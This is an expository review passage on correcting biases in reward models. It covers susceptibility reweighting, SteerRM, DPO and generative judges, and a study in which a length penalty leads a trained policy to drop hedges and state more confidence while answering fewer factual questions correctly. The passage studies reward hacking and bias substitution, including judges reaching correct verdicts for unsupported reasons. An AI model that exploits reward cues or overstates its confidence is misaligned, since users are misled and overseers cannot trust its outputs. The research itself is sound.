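Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, chose how much weight to give each training pair by predicting its effect on a benchmark. They first trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 reward model in the ordinary way, then sampled many slightly different settings of its parameters. For each training pair, they measured whether the settings that fitted it better also did better on RM-Bench's easy or hard pairs. The negative of this covariance, which they call a susceptibility, predicts how the benchmark loss would change if the pair counted for more in training. They then calculated weights for the training pairs that should make the model worse on the easy benchmark pairs and better on the hard ones, and trained again with those weights.

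| Training | Easy pairs | Same style | Hard pairs | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted, three targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Reweighted, fifteen targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With three targets, accuracy rose 14.2 points on hard pairs but fell 14.0 on easy ones. Removing a style bias should have this effect, since style had been helping on the easy pairs. Accuracy barely changed when both responses had the same style, so the model relied less on style but didn't get better at judging substance. The checked Skywork data, by contrast, also raised accuracy on same-style pairs, from 74.2% to 95.0% for the Llama versions.

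RewardBench 2 is the fairer test because RM-Bench supplied the targets, and results on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 and 4.3 points. The method does let developers trace side effects. When accuracy collapsed on one group of safety prompts, the researchers traced most of the collapse to a small class of training pairs and confirmed this by removing them. Weights calculated on the 9-billion-parameter model also worked on Gemma models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and partly on a Llama model.

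SteerRM uses a sparse autoencoder to find and switch off the internal features that respond to Markdown, without retraining the reward model. Wang, Donoway and Murfet cite SteerRM results in which a Llama-based reward model gained 10.3 points on hard pairs and lost 5.5 on easy ones.

### One bias in place of another

All of these methods count as successful if they reduce reliance on a known cue. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that a policy can respond to such a correction by changing in another way that nobody was measuring.

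They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning against the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, and subtracted a penalty for length:

corrected score = reward model's score − λ × (tokens / 100)

They used three values of λ, with four training runs for each.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty (λ = 0) | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
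| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence the policy stated | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, and the multiple-choice test showed no harm. But with the heavier penalty, the policy answered far fewer open questions correctly while stating slightly more confidence in its answers. Its confidence also predicted correctness less well. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes, so the penalty was responsible.

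Lamparth and colleagues explain that hedges take up words, and that reward models already score hedged answers lower. Under a length penalty, dropping hedges therefore raises the reward in two ways. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence of harm. Stated confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by 15, and a policy that had become worse at recalling facts for another reason would also look overconfident. The drop in accuracy also varied a lot between runs, with a 95% interval of 29% to 52% at the heavier penalty.

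Their theory explains how ordinary tests can miss such an outcome. Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of length, another surface cue and quality, each measured on a standard scale, and a developer subtracts the length term. The score had been pulling the policy towards longer responses, and with them towards whatever accompanies length in the policy's own writing. For the ideal policy with a KL penalty, removing the length term changes the averages as follows:

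change in the other cue = −(correlation of length with the other cue) / β

change in quality = −(correlation of length with quality) / β

The correlations are those among the starting policy's responses. The next table gives the four cases from the proof, with β set to 1 and one small correlation set to 0.1.

| Length and other cue | Length and quality | Change in other cue | Change in quality | Result |
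|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement, with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Only the starting policy differs between the rows. The reward model, the correction and the test data are the same, so any benchmark gives the same score in every row, even one based on perfect knowledge of quality. A benchmark of fixed responses therefore can't establish that a correction worked. To establish that, the developer has to optimise a policy against the corrected score and measure both the quality of its responses and the other cues in them.

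When Lamparth and colleagues did this for a published length correction, they found a problem that the usual figures don't show. Over all the responses in a chat benchmark, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models all favoured shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them this bias was stronger than their original length bias. The second result is the relevant one for best-of-n, which compares only responses to the same prompt. For one reward model, accuracy on school maths fell by 3.6 points.

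They also surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases and found none that reported enough to rule out substitution. Quality fell in at least one setting in five of the papers, counting the researchers' own retests. Twelve others reported better policies but didn't track a stated set of other cues. Many of those corrections may have worked, but the evidence is incomplete.

The substitutions are hard to predict from correlations alone. Across eight language models, responses that sided with someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. In the training experiment, the researchers found that a length penalty did not significantly change sycophancy, although this correlation suggests it would increase it. Correcting several cues together leaves fewer to exploit, but a model could still exploit a cue that wasn't corrected.

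### Implicit scores and written reasons

Using DPO instead of a separate reward model doesn't avoid these problems. DPO's score comes from rearranging the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty. With unlimited data and perfect training, it leads to the same policy as an explicit reward model trained on the same labels. If raters reward invented citations, DPO will make them more probable.

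In practice, an explicit reward model can score responses that the policy writes during training, and developers can test it before they use it, whereas standard DPO learns only from a fixed set of pairs. DPO's score also adds up over the tokens of a response. If training makes every token 1% more probable and β is 0.1, a response of 40 tokens gains 0.04 points and one of 400 tokens gains 0.40. This is one reason several variants of DPO correct for length.

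Generative reward models, which write out an assessment first, are more likely to catch errors that a little reasoning would expose. Liu and colleagues used difficult pairs with known answers to compare OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, with their best 8-billion-parameter model trained only on the checked pairs.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
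| Skywork-Reward-V2, one score per response | 76.6% | 75.5% | 89.3% | 78.6% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0% | 69.4% | 83.4% | 83.3% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% |

More reasoning effort added 20 points on reasoning problems and 17 on coding, but only about four on knowledge and maths. The pattern makes sense, because a judge can trace a program line by line but can't deduce a date it never learned. Current reasoning models would presumably do better in all four areas.

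If training rewards only the verdict, the model's written reasons may be wrong. Lai and colleagues found that a generative reward model can often match the human label for reasons that a reference explanation doesn't support. Their method, R-Align, also trains the model to match reference explanations. This should discourage the model from basing its verdict on a response's bullet points when the reference explanation concerns the user's distress. It also makes the reward model dependent on the people or models that wrote the explanations.

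### Errors that every rater shares

Changing the loss or the size of the dataset can't correct an error that every rater makes. If a detailed citation to articles that don't exist fools every rater, they give the same labels as they would if the citation made the response better. A training method that uses only those labels will therefore produce the same reward model in both cases, and it will be wrong in one of them. Correcting it requires information beyond those labels.

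| Change | Information it adds to the labels | Failure it could fix |
|---|---|---|
| More labels from the same raters | None of a new kind | Random label error; cues that the model exaggerates |
| A larger network, GRM or ANCHOR | Knowledge from pretraining | Quality that the network couldn't detect or had stopped using |
| Priority for pairs with a small prompt-free gap | None | Scores that ignore the question |
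| Ties | The developer's view that a cue is worthless | A known cue, including one that raters like |
| Reweighting by susceptibility | The benchmark's labels | A bias that the benchmark measures |
| Raters with tools | Facts that raters would otherwise miss | Shared errors that a search or a test exposes |
| Written reasoning | The model's own working, and any reference explanations | Shared errors that can be worked out from the response |

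Pretraining is the hardest of these to assess. A large network may be able to detect that a cited article doesn't exist, but its score may not reflect this. Finding out requires some pairs that someone has checked properly, and once a developer has those pairs, the developer can also train on them.
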